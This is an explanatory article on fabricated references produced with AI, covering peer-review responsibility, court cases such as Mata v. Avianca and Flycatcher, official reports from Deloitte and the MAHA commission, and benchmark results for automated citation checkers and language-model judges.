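When Xu and colleagues asked who is primarily responsible for verifying that references are authentic, 86 of 94 respondents chose authors and three chose reviewers. Authors pick the sources and are supposed to have read them. They can also look up each reference once, while three to five reviewers would each have to repeat the work. One of Fang and colleagues' interviewees thought checking every citation would be too heavy a burden for reviewers.

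Deciding who is to blame for a fabricated reference doesn't ensure that anyone finds it, because the authors who submit one are mostly those who did not check. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury, made long before chatbots, that 80% of authors had not read the full text of the papers they cited.

The argument for making reviewers responsible for checking references is that readers rely on them. Publication in a reviewed journal implies that experts have examined the evidence, and reviewers are often the only experts other than the authors who read the paper closely before it appears. They can also judge better than an editor whether a key reference supports the argument. Fang and colleagues think peer review should ideally be the main safeguard, though they accept that reviewers lack the time to check everything.

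Xu and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect reviewers to verify 30 to 50 references per paper. They cite the month their 16 assistants spent checking 2,530 references. But software had already cleared more than 99.8% of the total, leaving only the difficult cases, so a typical reference would take much less time. Their stronger argument is that reviewers are already overworked.

Conferences and journals could check every submission once, with the same software and the same standard. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 66 of 94 respondents firmly supported automatic reference checks at submission, and only three opposed them. Walters and Wilder had already suggested in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023) that editors and publishers might want to keep fabricated citations out. Audits since then have shown that a paper they cited was too optimistic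 in expecting few problems in the final versions of published articles. The main objection to automatic checks is false alarms, since organisers need people to confirm each flagged reference, as ICLR did.

Fang and colleagues want authors, reviewers and venues to share the work of checking references. They propose that authors link each citation to the passage they rely on and perhaps explain why they chose it, while organisers give reviewers clearer instructions. A link would make it much faster to check whether a source supports a claim, and it would be hard to provide for a source that does not exist. Each group might assume another has done the checks, so venues would need to assign each check to someone. Authors would still be responsible for their references, but it would make sense for organisers to check that the sources exist, which needs no expertise in most cases, and for reviewers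 to check whether the key references support the paper's conclusions.

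## Invented sources in court filings and official reports

Unlike a journal submission, a court filing is read by opposing lawyers who want to find fault with it and by a judge who may have to rely on the cases it cites. Both can search extensive records of past decisions, yet invented cases still reach judges, and a few have ended up in judges' own rulings. Judges often explain in public orders what went wrong, so we can usually tell who wrote the text, who checked it and who noticed the fakes.

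### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyers replied on 1 March 2023 with a filing that cited several decisions in his favour. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) reconstructs how that filing was put together.

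Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research and write the filing that cited invented cases in Mata v. Avianca. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar, but did not look up any of the cases or ask about the research. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

Avianca's lawyers caught the fakes two weeks later, telling the court that they could not find most of the cases and listing seven. Judge Castel searched too and could not find several of them. In April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca signed an affidavit that Schwartz had prepared, with excerpts from all but one of the decisions. ChatGPT had also written the fake opinions.

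One of these was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly from a federal appeals court. The court's clerk confirmed it was not genuine. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and the plaintiff's name changes partway through. The opinion also cites other decisions that do not exist, including the one LoDuca could not produce.

Schwartz had searched for Varghese himself and failed to find it. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access and never imagined ChatGPT could have made it up. Castel could not tell whether Schwartz searched before the first filing or only before the affidavit. Either way, Schwartz explained away accurate evidence that the case did not exist, much as a journal reviewer might assume that a search had missed an obscure paper.

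Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean soon after Avianca questioned the cases. Even the lawyers defending them listed three of the fake cases in the table of authorities in the first version of their brief, though they noticed and corrected the mistake themselves.

### Checks inside the law firm

Schwartz could say he didn't know ChatGPT invented cases, but that excuse was hard to believe by June 2025, when Steven Feldman filed a brief in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many sellers that a toy company had sued for trademark infringement. According to Judge Katherine Polk Failla's *Opinion and Order* of February 2026, Feldman said he ran some of the brief's arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used the AI citation checker Paxton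 AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He did not check the citations himself. When Failla remarked that a quarter of his cases did not exist, he replied that it was 14 out of 60.

Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, spotted the problem within two days. He emailed Feldman a list of at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real cases that did not contain the words Feldman quoted. If Feldman's total of 14 is complete, MacMull found at least 93% of the fabricated cases. But Feldman may have based his total on MacMull's list, so this is only a rough indication of how many a lawyer can find by looking up every citation.

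It is hard to say how much the three rounds of AI review prove, because the account of them comes from Feldman, whose answers Failla found evasive and often inconsistent. She also did not believe his suggestion that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Whatever checks he ran, the brief still contained the fake citations when he filed it.

MacMull asked Feldman to withdraw the brief and told the court when Feldman did not. MacMull said his professional obligations required him to report it. He had little to gain from discrediting the brief, because he and Feldman were both asking the court to dismiss the toy company's claims. *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, nevertheless calls the person who raised the alarm opposing counsel.

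Feldman's written explanation to the court contained a false quotation from the *Mata* ruling. Failla became suspicious because Feldman's prose had changed sharply between filings, and the court traced the quotation to an article about *Mata*. Feldman's next brief cited a nonexistent case, which MacMull also caught. Failla entered a default judgment against Feldman's client, Affable, without deciding on its arguments.

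Involving more people doesn't always help. At an Illinois firm, each partner assumed another had checked the citations. The same can happen wherever several people review a text, including at conferences, which is one reason not to treat reviewers as independent when estimating how much they catch together. In Louisiana, a lawyer's clerk caught fake cases in a draft, but the lawyer then had the AI correct them. A reviewer's report of a fake similarly achieves little if the author asks another model for a replacement and doesn't look it up.

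### When judges rely on the fakes

#### Lacey v. State Farm

In this California insurance dispute, the federal trial court for the Los Angeles area (C.D. Cal.) appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as *special master*, an outsider who handles part of a case. He asked both sides for short briefs on which of State Farm's documents were privileged. His 2025 order describes what the plaintiff's lawyers sent him in April.

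Trent Copeland, a lawyer at the firm Ellis George, used several AI tools to prepare an outline. He sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who built the brief on it. They did not know he had used AI and did not ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist.

State Farm's lawyers had no chance to warn Wilner about the other side's citations, because both sides filed at the same time. He caught the problem because he found the cited authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, and went to read them. One was a real 1985 decision that did not contain the long passage the opposing lawyers had quoted from it. Wilner emailed those lawyers about two authorities he couldn't confirm. They sent a new version the same day without those two, but it still had about half a dozen other errors.

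Wilner's first reading therefore exposed two of about nine faulty citations. He learned the full extent only after he ordered the lawyers to explain. The case involves one reader and one brief, and the nine include altered references and invented quotations. But it shows that a reader can catch a fake and still miss most of the others, especially if the lawyers fix only what the reader has pointed out.

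He struck the briefs, denied the plaintiff's request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that the fake citations had almost ended up in a judicial order, which he found scarier than their appearance in a brief.

#### Shahid v. Esaam

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge refused a wife's request to reopen her divorce, and the order cited two cases that do not exist. The Georgia Court of Appeals concluded that the husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. Judges in many US courts ask the winning side to write a draft, which the judge then signs. The judge is the last person to review the draft, so invented cases can end up in the order if the judge trusts it without checking the citations.

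The wife pointed out the fakes on appeal. The husband's lawyer responded with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The lawyer cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. The appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

#### Judges Wingate and Neals

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had drafted with AI. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools and universities. His order of 20 July named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that are not in the law. Two days later, the state's lawyers asked him to clarify the order, and he replaced it the next day. According to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* (2026), Wingate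 later told a senator that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with the draft.

The replacement order also cited a nonexistent case, "Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk". The newspaper Mississippi Today noticed it within a week, according to the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy in *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025). But Wingate later incorporated the order into a longer-lasting injunction, with an invented citation still in it. The appeals court judges wrote that this hallucination came to light at oral argument, in an opinion quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). The argument was on 31 August 2026, 13 months after the newspaper's article.

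In October 2026 the appeals court overturned the injunction and gave the case to another judge. The judges objected that Wingate had cut the invented facts from his first order without explaining why the order should still stand, according to an extract in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026).

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew his decision in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix after the company's lawyers wrote to him that it misstated the outcomes of some cases and attributed quotations to decisions that do not contain them. Neals explained that a student intern had used ChatGPT without permission. Both judges said that the drafts had not gone through their chambers' usual review, so the episodes don't show whether that review would have caught the errors.

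An Oklahoma state judge has admitted that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases. He told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research, according to the law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

### What Charlotin's database records

There are many more cases than these well-known ones. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting them in April 2025. By late November 2026 he had identified 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. His count in mid-August was about 1,870. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom. It reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, as Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

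Each entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a decision in which a court discussed the use of AI and, in most cases, found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, typically fake citations. Charlotin states that the list does not cover all fake citations in court filings.

#### Who files them

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 US entries. Of these, 885 (59%) came from people representing themselves and 587 (39%) from lawyers. The number from lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

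Most of the lawyers' cases involve small firms. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, published an analysis of 114 US cases from the database, and 90% of the firms were solo practices or small firms. Such firms probably have fewer people to check a brief and less access to paid databases. But many American lawyers work in them, and we can't say how much riskier their work is without knowing how many filings they produce.

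A separate analysis by the company LawDistrict covers 3,609 errors in US cases. According to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), 53% of the errors were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. The true share of fabricated citations is probably lower, because a lookup is enough to detect them, while detecting a misrepresentation requires reading the case.

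#### Who detects them

The database has columns for the court, the party who used AI, the tool, the type of error and the penalty, but none for who noticed the fake. The written summaries sometimes include this, as in the entry for *Mata*, where Avianca's lawyers and the court challenged the cases. Someone could estimate how often an opponent, a judge or anyone else raised the problem first, to within about seven percentage points, by reading a random sample of 200 decisions.

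The database can't give a catch rate, because an invented case enters it only if someone notices the fake, the court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, that lawyers quietly corrected, or that judges ignored because the filing was going to fail anyway. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but the number of detected cases can't confirm it.

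The trend over time is also hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models, but part of it may come from delays in adding cases to the database. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but the database had only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have come from earlier quarters, assuming Charlotin removed none. More late additions will probably follow and raise the counts for recent quarters.

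A better estimate is possible because most US court filings are public, unlike manuscripts submitted to journals. A researcher could draw a random sample of briefs, look up every citation, and check the rest of each case file to see whether the opponent or the judge mentioned the fakes. The sample might need to include thousands of briefs because fabricated citations may be rare, but the study would measure what courts catch in practice without planting fake citations.

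### Why courts may catch more than journals

#### An opponent with a motive

In most of the cases above, the person who noticed the fakes represented another party.

| Case | Who wrote the text | Review beforehand | Who noticed | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Lawyer using ChatGPT | Colleague read for style | Opposing lawyers | Two weeks after filing |
| *Flycatcher* | Lawyer using AI | Three AI checks, by his account | Another defendant's lawyer | Within two days |
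| *Lacey* | Two law firms, from an AI outline | Apparently none | Special master | Same day |
| *Shahid* | Husband's lawyer, apparently | Judge signed the order | The wife's side | On appeal, after the ruling |
| Wingate's order | Law clerk using Perplexity | Usual review skipped | State's lawyers, then a newspaper | Two days, then about a week |
| Neals's opinion | Intern using ChatGPT | Usual review skipped | The company's lawyers | About three weeks |

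Unlike journal reviewers, who gain nothing by exposing a fake citation, lawyers may win an argument by showing that the other side invented its cases. They also have to respond to each case that matters, which usually means reading it, so like librarians they have a reason to look for the source.

The table can't show how often opponents notice fakes, because it includes only those that somebody caught. Some opponents have missed them, as in one New York appeal where judges preparing for oral argument found at least three apparently fictitious cases in the plaintiff's brief, as well as ten that misrepresented the law. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, Judge Hector LaSalle then asked the other side's lawyer why he had not raised the errors.

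According to an article on the legal site Xira, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations in the 2025 case *Noland v. Land of the Free*, but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees because that side's lawyers had not alerted the court to the fakes. The ruling gives lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' citations.

Checking also takes the opponent time and money. State Farm's lawyers put the cost of preparing their *Lacey* brief and attending the sanctions hearing at nearly $25,000, and Wilner awarded them $5,000. An opponent without a lawyer may not know how to check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson argue in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) that when people file without checking, the work shifts to opponents, clerks and judges, whom courts consider badly placed to do it. They also cite cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time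 for not checking AI-generated citations, which is also the obstacle journal reviewers mention most.

#### Records of past cases

A citation to a published US decision includes the volume and page where the decision is printed. The citation for Varghese gave volume 925, page 1339 of the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints federal appeals court decisions. That page belongs to a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*. An invented citation is therefore likely to lead to another case or to nothing, and the clerk of the court can settle any remaining doubt. Journal articles have volumes and pages too, but they are spread over thousands of journals, and many conference papers and preprints have neither.

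The records are less complete for decisions that courts do not formally publish. Lawyers often cite these by a number from Westlaw, a subscription database, and someone without a subscription may be unable to look them up. Feldman blamed this for some of his errors, but Failla pointed out that the case he meant to cite in his last brief was published and that he had cited it correctly before. Liu and colleagues see limited access as a disadvantage for people without lawyers, who file most of the fakes in Charlotin's database.

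Free tools can do some of the checking. Nadia Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) describes those offered by the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. Schwartz testified that he had known about free sites where he could enter a citation and read the decision.

#### Sanctions and filing rules

Federal courts had rules against false citations before language models existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A federal appeals court held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must at least read the cases they rely on. Peer reviewers and authors rarely face such an explicit duty.

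Some courts have added rules for AI. Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeals court that removed Wingate from the Mississippi case considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. Another certificate might not help, because LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the *Mata* filing was true without looking up any of the cases.

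Penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. These amounts, which include other parties' legal fees as well as fines, had a median of $3,000 and reached about $110,000 in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Courts flagged a professional sanction, such as a suspension, in 116 entries. Several judges have written that they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the problem at once.

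Sanctions mostly affect how many fake citations lawyers file, not how many of them readers catch. They may even lower the number reported if lawyers quietly withdraw the fakes. Their effect on lawyers' behavior is unclear. Liu and colleagues quote a judge who imposed a larger penalty in 2025 because smaller ones had not deterred lawyers, and they found in June 2026 that filings with fabricated citations were still increasing. The later decline in Charlotin's quarterly counts might reflect deterrence, better models or the delay in adding cases.

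Courts can also impose consequences when they discover fake citations. The judge in *Couvrette* found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they supported was a cover-up rather than a correction. Wilner and Failla struck entire briefs. A journal that lets authors delete a fabricated reference may leave the unsupported claim in print.

For these reasons, courts probably catch a larger share of fabricated references than journals do, at least when both sides have lawyers and the cited case matters to the outcome. Nobody has measured either share in a way that allows a direct comparison.

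### Reports without an opponent

Reports by consultants and governments can affect many people, but nobody involved has the job of challenging them. The authors want to finish the report, and the client wants to use it.

#### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises people on welfare who miss their obligations. The report, which the department published in July 2025, contained invented references and a false quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Neither Deloitte's own checks nor the department's caught them.

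Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found about 20 errors in the report. It credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor, with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He told the Associated Press he knew at once that the book was either an AI's invention or a very well-kept secret. He alerted journalists, who reported the errors in August.

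Deloitte issued a corrected report in October, with a note that it had used a version of GPT-4o, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The reference list shrank from 141 entries to 127. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge noticed that the corrected report replaced some single fake references with several real ones, and he took this as a sign that the original claims had not been based on any particular evidence. The same concern led the judges in *Couvrette* and the Mississippi appeal to reject corrections that only removed the fakes.

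#### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On 22 May 2025 a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of its more than 500 references did not appear to exist.

The journalists looked up the references and contacted the researchers named in them. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, told them she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the report cited with her as first author. Other researchers said the report misdescribed papers they had written. The Washington Post then found that some of the web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software inserts, which strongly suggests someone had used ChatGPT for at least some of the references.

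The White House called the problems "formatting issues" and replaced the file. It did not explain who had checked the original, so we don't know whether a reviewer missed the fakes or no one looked.

The seven fakes make up roughly 1.4% of the report's 500 or so references, far more than the one in 3,650 that Xu and colleagues found untraceable in computing papers. The comparison is unfair, because the report became news for its fakes. Less prominent reports may contain as many and never attract a journalist or a specialist who knows the supposed author. Both reports came out under official names before anyone outside could check them, whereas in a lawsuit the other side normally sees a brief before the judge rules on it.

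## What automated reference checkers find and miss

A program can look up every reference in a paper or report before publication, which few reviewers have time to do. Software found the references that led ICLR to reject 647 submissions, and several free checkers now do similar work. In recent tests, the best checkers caught more than nine in ten fabricated references. But many also flagged a large share of the real ones, and since most references are real, false alarms can easily outnumber fakes.

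### How a checker works

Most checkers extract the references from a document, split each one into title, authors, venue and year, look the work up in databases, and score how closely the best record matches. Many then search the web for any works they haven't found before reporting a result. Each step can produce a false alarm or a miss.

#### Extracting the references

A PDF records where each character sits on the page but not where one reference ends and the next begins, so a checker can cut a title short or mix it with an author's name. The search then fails, and a real work looks missing. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* traced most failed lookups to such errors, based on its own classification.

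Li and colleagues, who collected the ICLR fakes, compared parsing methods in CiteTracer, the checker they built. A parser with fixed rules read 85.6% of author lists and 92.0% of venues correctly. When a language model reread the extracted text, the figures rose to 98.2% and 99.7%. Also giving the model an image of each reference raised its accuracy on titles from 96.5% to 98.5%. At that rate, a checker would still misread about three titles across five papers with 40 references each.

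Parsing can also cause misses, because a checker can't flag a reference it never extracted. When Li and colleagues ran the open-source checker Hallucinator on PDFs, it returned verdicts on only 1,379 of 2,147 references.

#### Searching the databases

No database lists every work. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested citation checkers in *HALLMARK* and found that Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv each lack many real papers that the others have. When they let the model GPT-5.1 look up references in these databases, it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, and it wrongly flagged 48% of the real references. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it or if a record contradicts its details.

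Reports and web pages are a common source of false alarms. Of the 1,791 valid references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged, 490 were to websites, blogs, code repositories and other non-academic sources. People found the other 1,301 only by searching extensively. Works in other languages can also cause false alarms, as ICLR found when authors had translated the titles. Databases are slow to add recent papers, and they limit how many requests a program can make. A checker that gets no response from an overloaded database may report that the work doesn't exist.

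Automated checkers can miss a fake when a database has a record of it, as Google Scholar may if other papers have cited it. Many checkers also store the references they have already verified, to save time. The system in *CiteAudit* immediately passes any reference that is more than 92% similar to a stored one. A fake that differs from a stored reference by one word could presumably pass this way, and a fake stored by mistake would pass every time.

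Checking only the DOI, a paper's permanent link, is much weaker. A program that did this caught 22% of the false references in Kim and colleagues' test. Many false references have no DOI or have one that belongs to another paper.

#### Scoring the match

Checkers have to tolerate small differences in titles, because authors abbreviate them and PDFs garble them. Xu and colleagues' 90% threshold for titles allows a wrong word or two in a long title. Only 0.4% of the references in published papers scored 90% or lower, compared with 50.3% of those that models wrote from memory. Comparing titles can't detect false authors, however.

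Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a checker that also compares authors and venues. It runs on AtomGPT, a website of AI tools for materials science, and finds the closest papers in Semantic Scholar. It then gives each field a score from 0 to 100 and combines them:

$$S = 0.60\,s_{\text{title}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{authors}} + 0.15\,s_{\text{venue}}$$

A reference with a score of 80 or more counts as verified, one from 60 to 79 as partial, and anything lower as likely hallucinated.

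Neralla and colleagues ran the checker on the 100 fake citations that GPTZero had found in NeurIPS papers. It labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and 6 as verified. The catch rate was therefore 94% if someone follows up the partial matches and 66% if not.

The authors' names exposed most of the fakes. Every reference was false, but the average title score was 62, compared with 8 for authors. The formula gives the title more than twice as much weight as the authors. The six fakes the checker missed all had title scores above 92.

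In two of the six, the title matched a real paper perfectly, but only a third of the authors matched and the program had extracted no venue. The checker replaces a missing score with the title's score, so each fake scored 0.60 × 100 + 0.25 × 33.3 + 0.15 × 100 = 83.3 and passed as verified. If the missing venue had counted as zero, each would have scored 68.3, and the checker would have labelled it partial.

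This test doesn't measure how often the checker flags real references, because it included none. A program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The catch rate may also be lower for fakes in general, because GPTZero's software had already found all 100 of these, and its list would leave out fakes that are hard for software to find.

#### Searching the web and giving a verdict

Web searches help checkers verify reports, blog posts and papers that databases lack. When Li and colleagues removed web search from CiteTracer, its accuracy fell substantially. But a search may return a page that merely cites the fake, such as another paper's reference list, and the checker may treat that page as evidence that the work exists.

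Most checkers then label each reference real or fake. CiteTracer adds a third label, "potential", for references that the evidence can't settle, such as those that list an author under a nickname, cite a non-academic source, or give page numbers that no database records. In Li and colleagues' main test, exact matching by fixed rules settled 61.7% of the references, and language models that each specialised in one label classified another 34.7%. When a single general model replaced these specialists, the F1 score for the "potential" label, which combines precision and catch rate, fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100.

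The ranking of the checkers in Kim and colleagues' test also depended on whether a real work with a wrong venue or other false details counted as hallucinated. A checker's overall score may largely reflect how well it spots these altered references, so it may be a poor guide for a conference that wants to reject only papers that cite invented works.

### How well current checkers do

#### CiteAudit

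*CiteAudit* tests checkers on 6,475 real and 2,967 false citations. The researchers made 2,500 of the false ones by changing real references, for example by rewording a title, adding an invented co-author or shifting the year. Most of these are altered references rather than fabricated ones. The other 467 are naturally occurring errors from papers and public archives. The table shows the share of false citations each system caught and the share of real ones it wrongly flagged.

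| System | Researchers' changes: caught | Researchers' changes: false alarms | Natural errors: caught | Natural errors: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit*'s own system | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |

*CiteAudit* concludes that the two sets give consistent results, partly because GPTZero caught the same share of false citations in both. But that comparison leaves out the real citations, where the results differ greatly. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the second. The researchers noticed that chatbots do not reliably search even when told to, which might explain some of the difference.

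The researchers' own system did best on both sets. They also wrote the matching rules that determine which citations count as false, so the system would probably do worse on a test someone else designed.

#### Source or It Didn't Happen

Li and colleagues made a similar test of 2,450 references from real ones, each with at most one kind of change. They compared CiteTracer with three chatbots and two existing checkers. These are the results for the references in PDF form:

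| System | False references labelled hallucinated | Real references labelled hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | 99.8% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.0% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.9% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 67.5% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.8% | 6.8% |
| Hallucinator | 26.5% | 17.1% |

CiteTracer caught the most, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 raised fewer false alarms. The test favours CiteTracer, because its designers built both around the same list of error types. CiteTracer also labelled 97.5% of 1,000 biomedical references correctly, but those came from the same procedure as the test references.

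They also ran CiteTracer on 957 references that conference chairs had confirmed as fabricated, 807 from ICLR and 150 from an unnamed conference. It labelled 929 (97.1%) as hallucinated and the other 28 as potential, so none passed as real. Like the AtomGPT test, this one included no real references, so it could not measure the false alarm rate. Software had also originally found the ICLR fakes.

#### The July 2026 review

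In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five freely available checkers built by others. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found problems in 33, including nonexistent works, wrong authors and broken links.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
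| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

The best checkers caught nearly all of the 33 problem references, but about half of their flags were wrong. The test was small, and 26 of the problem references came from one document, so a checker that handled that document's layout badly would have looked much worse.

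Badalova and Mayr probably counted some of RefChecker's milder warnings, about details such as the year, among its 36 false alarms. That would help explain why their result seems to conflict with the audit by Russinovich and colleagues, who used RefChecker to estimate that about 5% of papers at two conferences had at least two fake references. In that audit, RefChecker usually labelled fewer than 1% of references as likely hallucinated. If it had called half of all sound references fake, the audit would have found fakes in every paper.

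Hallucinator caught 88% of the problem references here but only 26.5% in Li and colleagues' test. It classifies references by title and authors, so it would pass many in which only the venue, year or link was false. A catch rate for one of these tools therefore means little unless we know what kinds of errors the test contained.

### Asking a language model to judge

Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is easier than setting up a checker. Xu and colleagues tried this with the 13 models from their benchmark, using 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their audit of conference papers. They asked each model about one reference at a time, with web search and step-by-step reasoning turned on.

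On average, the models classified 38% of the references correctly, while guessing would have given about 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst, at 27%. Only ERNIE-4.5 did better than chance, at 56%, by labeling nearly every reference fake. It caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

A model that guesses at random should score about 50%, so a score of 38% suggests that the references were misleading. The references that people confirmed by hand in the audit were mostly ones the software had failed to match. If the 50 valid references came from that group, they would have been obscure or badly garbled, while the invalid ones had looked plausible enough to get through peer review. The search settings may also not have worked, as in the rest of the benchmark. That score is therefore a poor guide to how models judge ordinary references.

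Newer models do much better in Kim and colleagues' test. In its main part, the models judged 1,119 references, slightly more than half of them false, without searching. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 caught 91% and 92% of the false references and wrongly flagged 15% and 16% of the real ones. Both would be about 88% accurate on a set that is half real and half false, like Xu and colleagues'. GPT-5.4 caught 77% and wrongly flagged 23%. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91%, but it flagged most references, including 70% of the real ones.

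Some of the improvement comes from easier references. Nearly all the real references were papers from leading machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, which recent models have probably seen in training. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%. The rates for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, perhaps because their training data is more recent.

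The rates are also unstable. Changing the wording of the prompt moved a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of the real references in May 2026 and 15% of the same references in September. Kim and colleagues attribute the increase to changes in the online services that run the models. Anyone who uses a chatbot to check references should periodically test it on known references with their own prompt.

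Database access raised both the catch rate and the number of false alarms. GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the false references with lookups and 84% without, but its false alarm rate rose from 41% to 48%. A two-stage system did better, catching 99% and wrongly flagging 3.7%. A rule-based program checked every reference first and passed only the uncertain ones to Sonnet 4.6, which could search. Kim and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound on performance because they developed the rule-based program alongside the test.

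A program can also judge a reference by its text alone. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, describes one by Naser that uses 27 features of the text and no lookups. Given one reference that a database search had confirmed and one it had not, the program would rate the unconfirmed one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. This could help someone choose which references to look up first. But some of the unconfirmed references were probably real works that the search had missed, so the program may partly have learned to recognize such works.

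### Why most flags can be wrong

A checker's precision depends on how common fakes are, as well as on how good the checker is. If $p$ is the share of references that are fabricated, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the share of real references that the checker wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a conference runs a checker on 40,000 references, or about 1,000 papers, and the checker catches 90% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 2% of real ones. These figures are illustrative, but a fabrication rate of 0.3% is close to the rates that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv and PubMed Central in 2025. A rate of 20% is more typical of a reference list taken straight from one of the better models without search.

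| | 0.3% fabricated | 20% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 120 | 8,000 |
| Fabricated references flagged | 108 | 7,200 |
| Real references flagged | 798 | 640 |
| Precision | 12% | 92% |

Only 12% of the same checker's flags are correct on published papers, compared with 92% on raw chatbot output. Someone who found it reliable on chatbot output could badly misjudge authors by trusting it on published papers.

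In Xu and colleagues' screening, 739 of 2,530 flags (29%) were confirmed, which is better than 12% even though only about one in 3,000 references in their collection was bad. The screening did better because it had a very low false alarm rate. At a false alarm rate of 2%, it would have raised about 44,000 false alarms. The trade-off was probably a lower catch rate, because it passed any reference whose title it could find.

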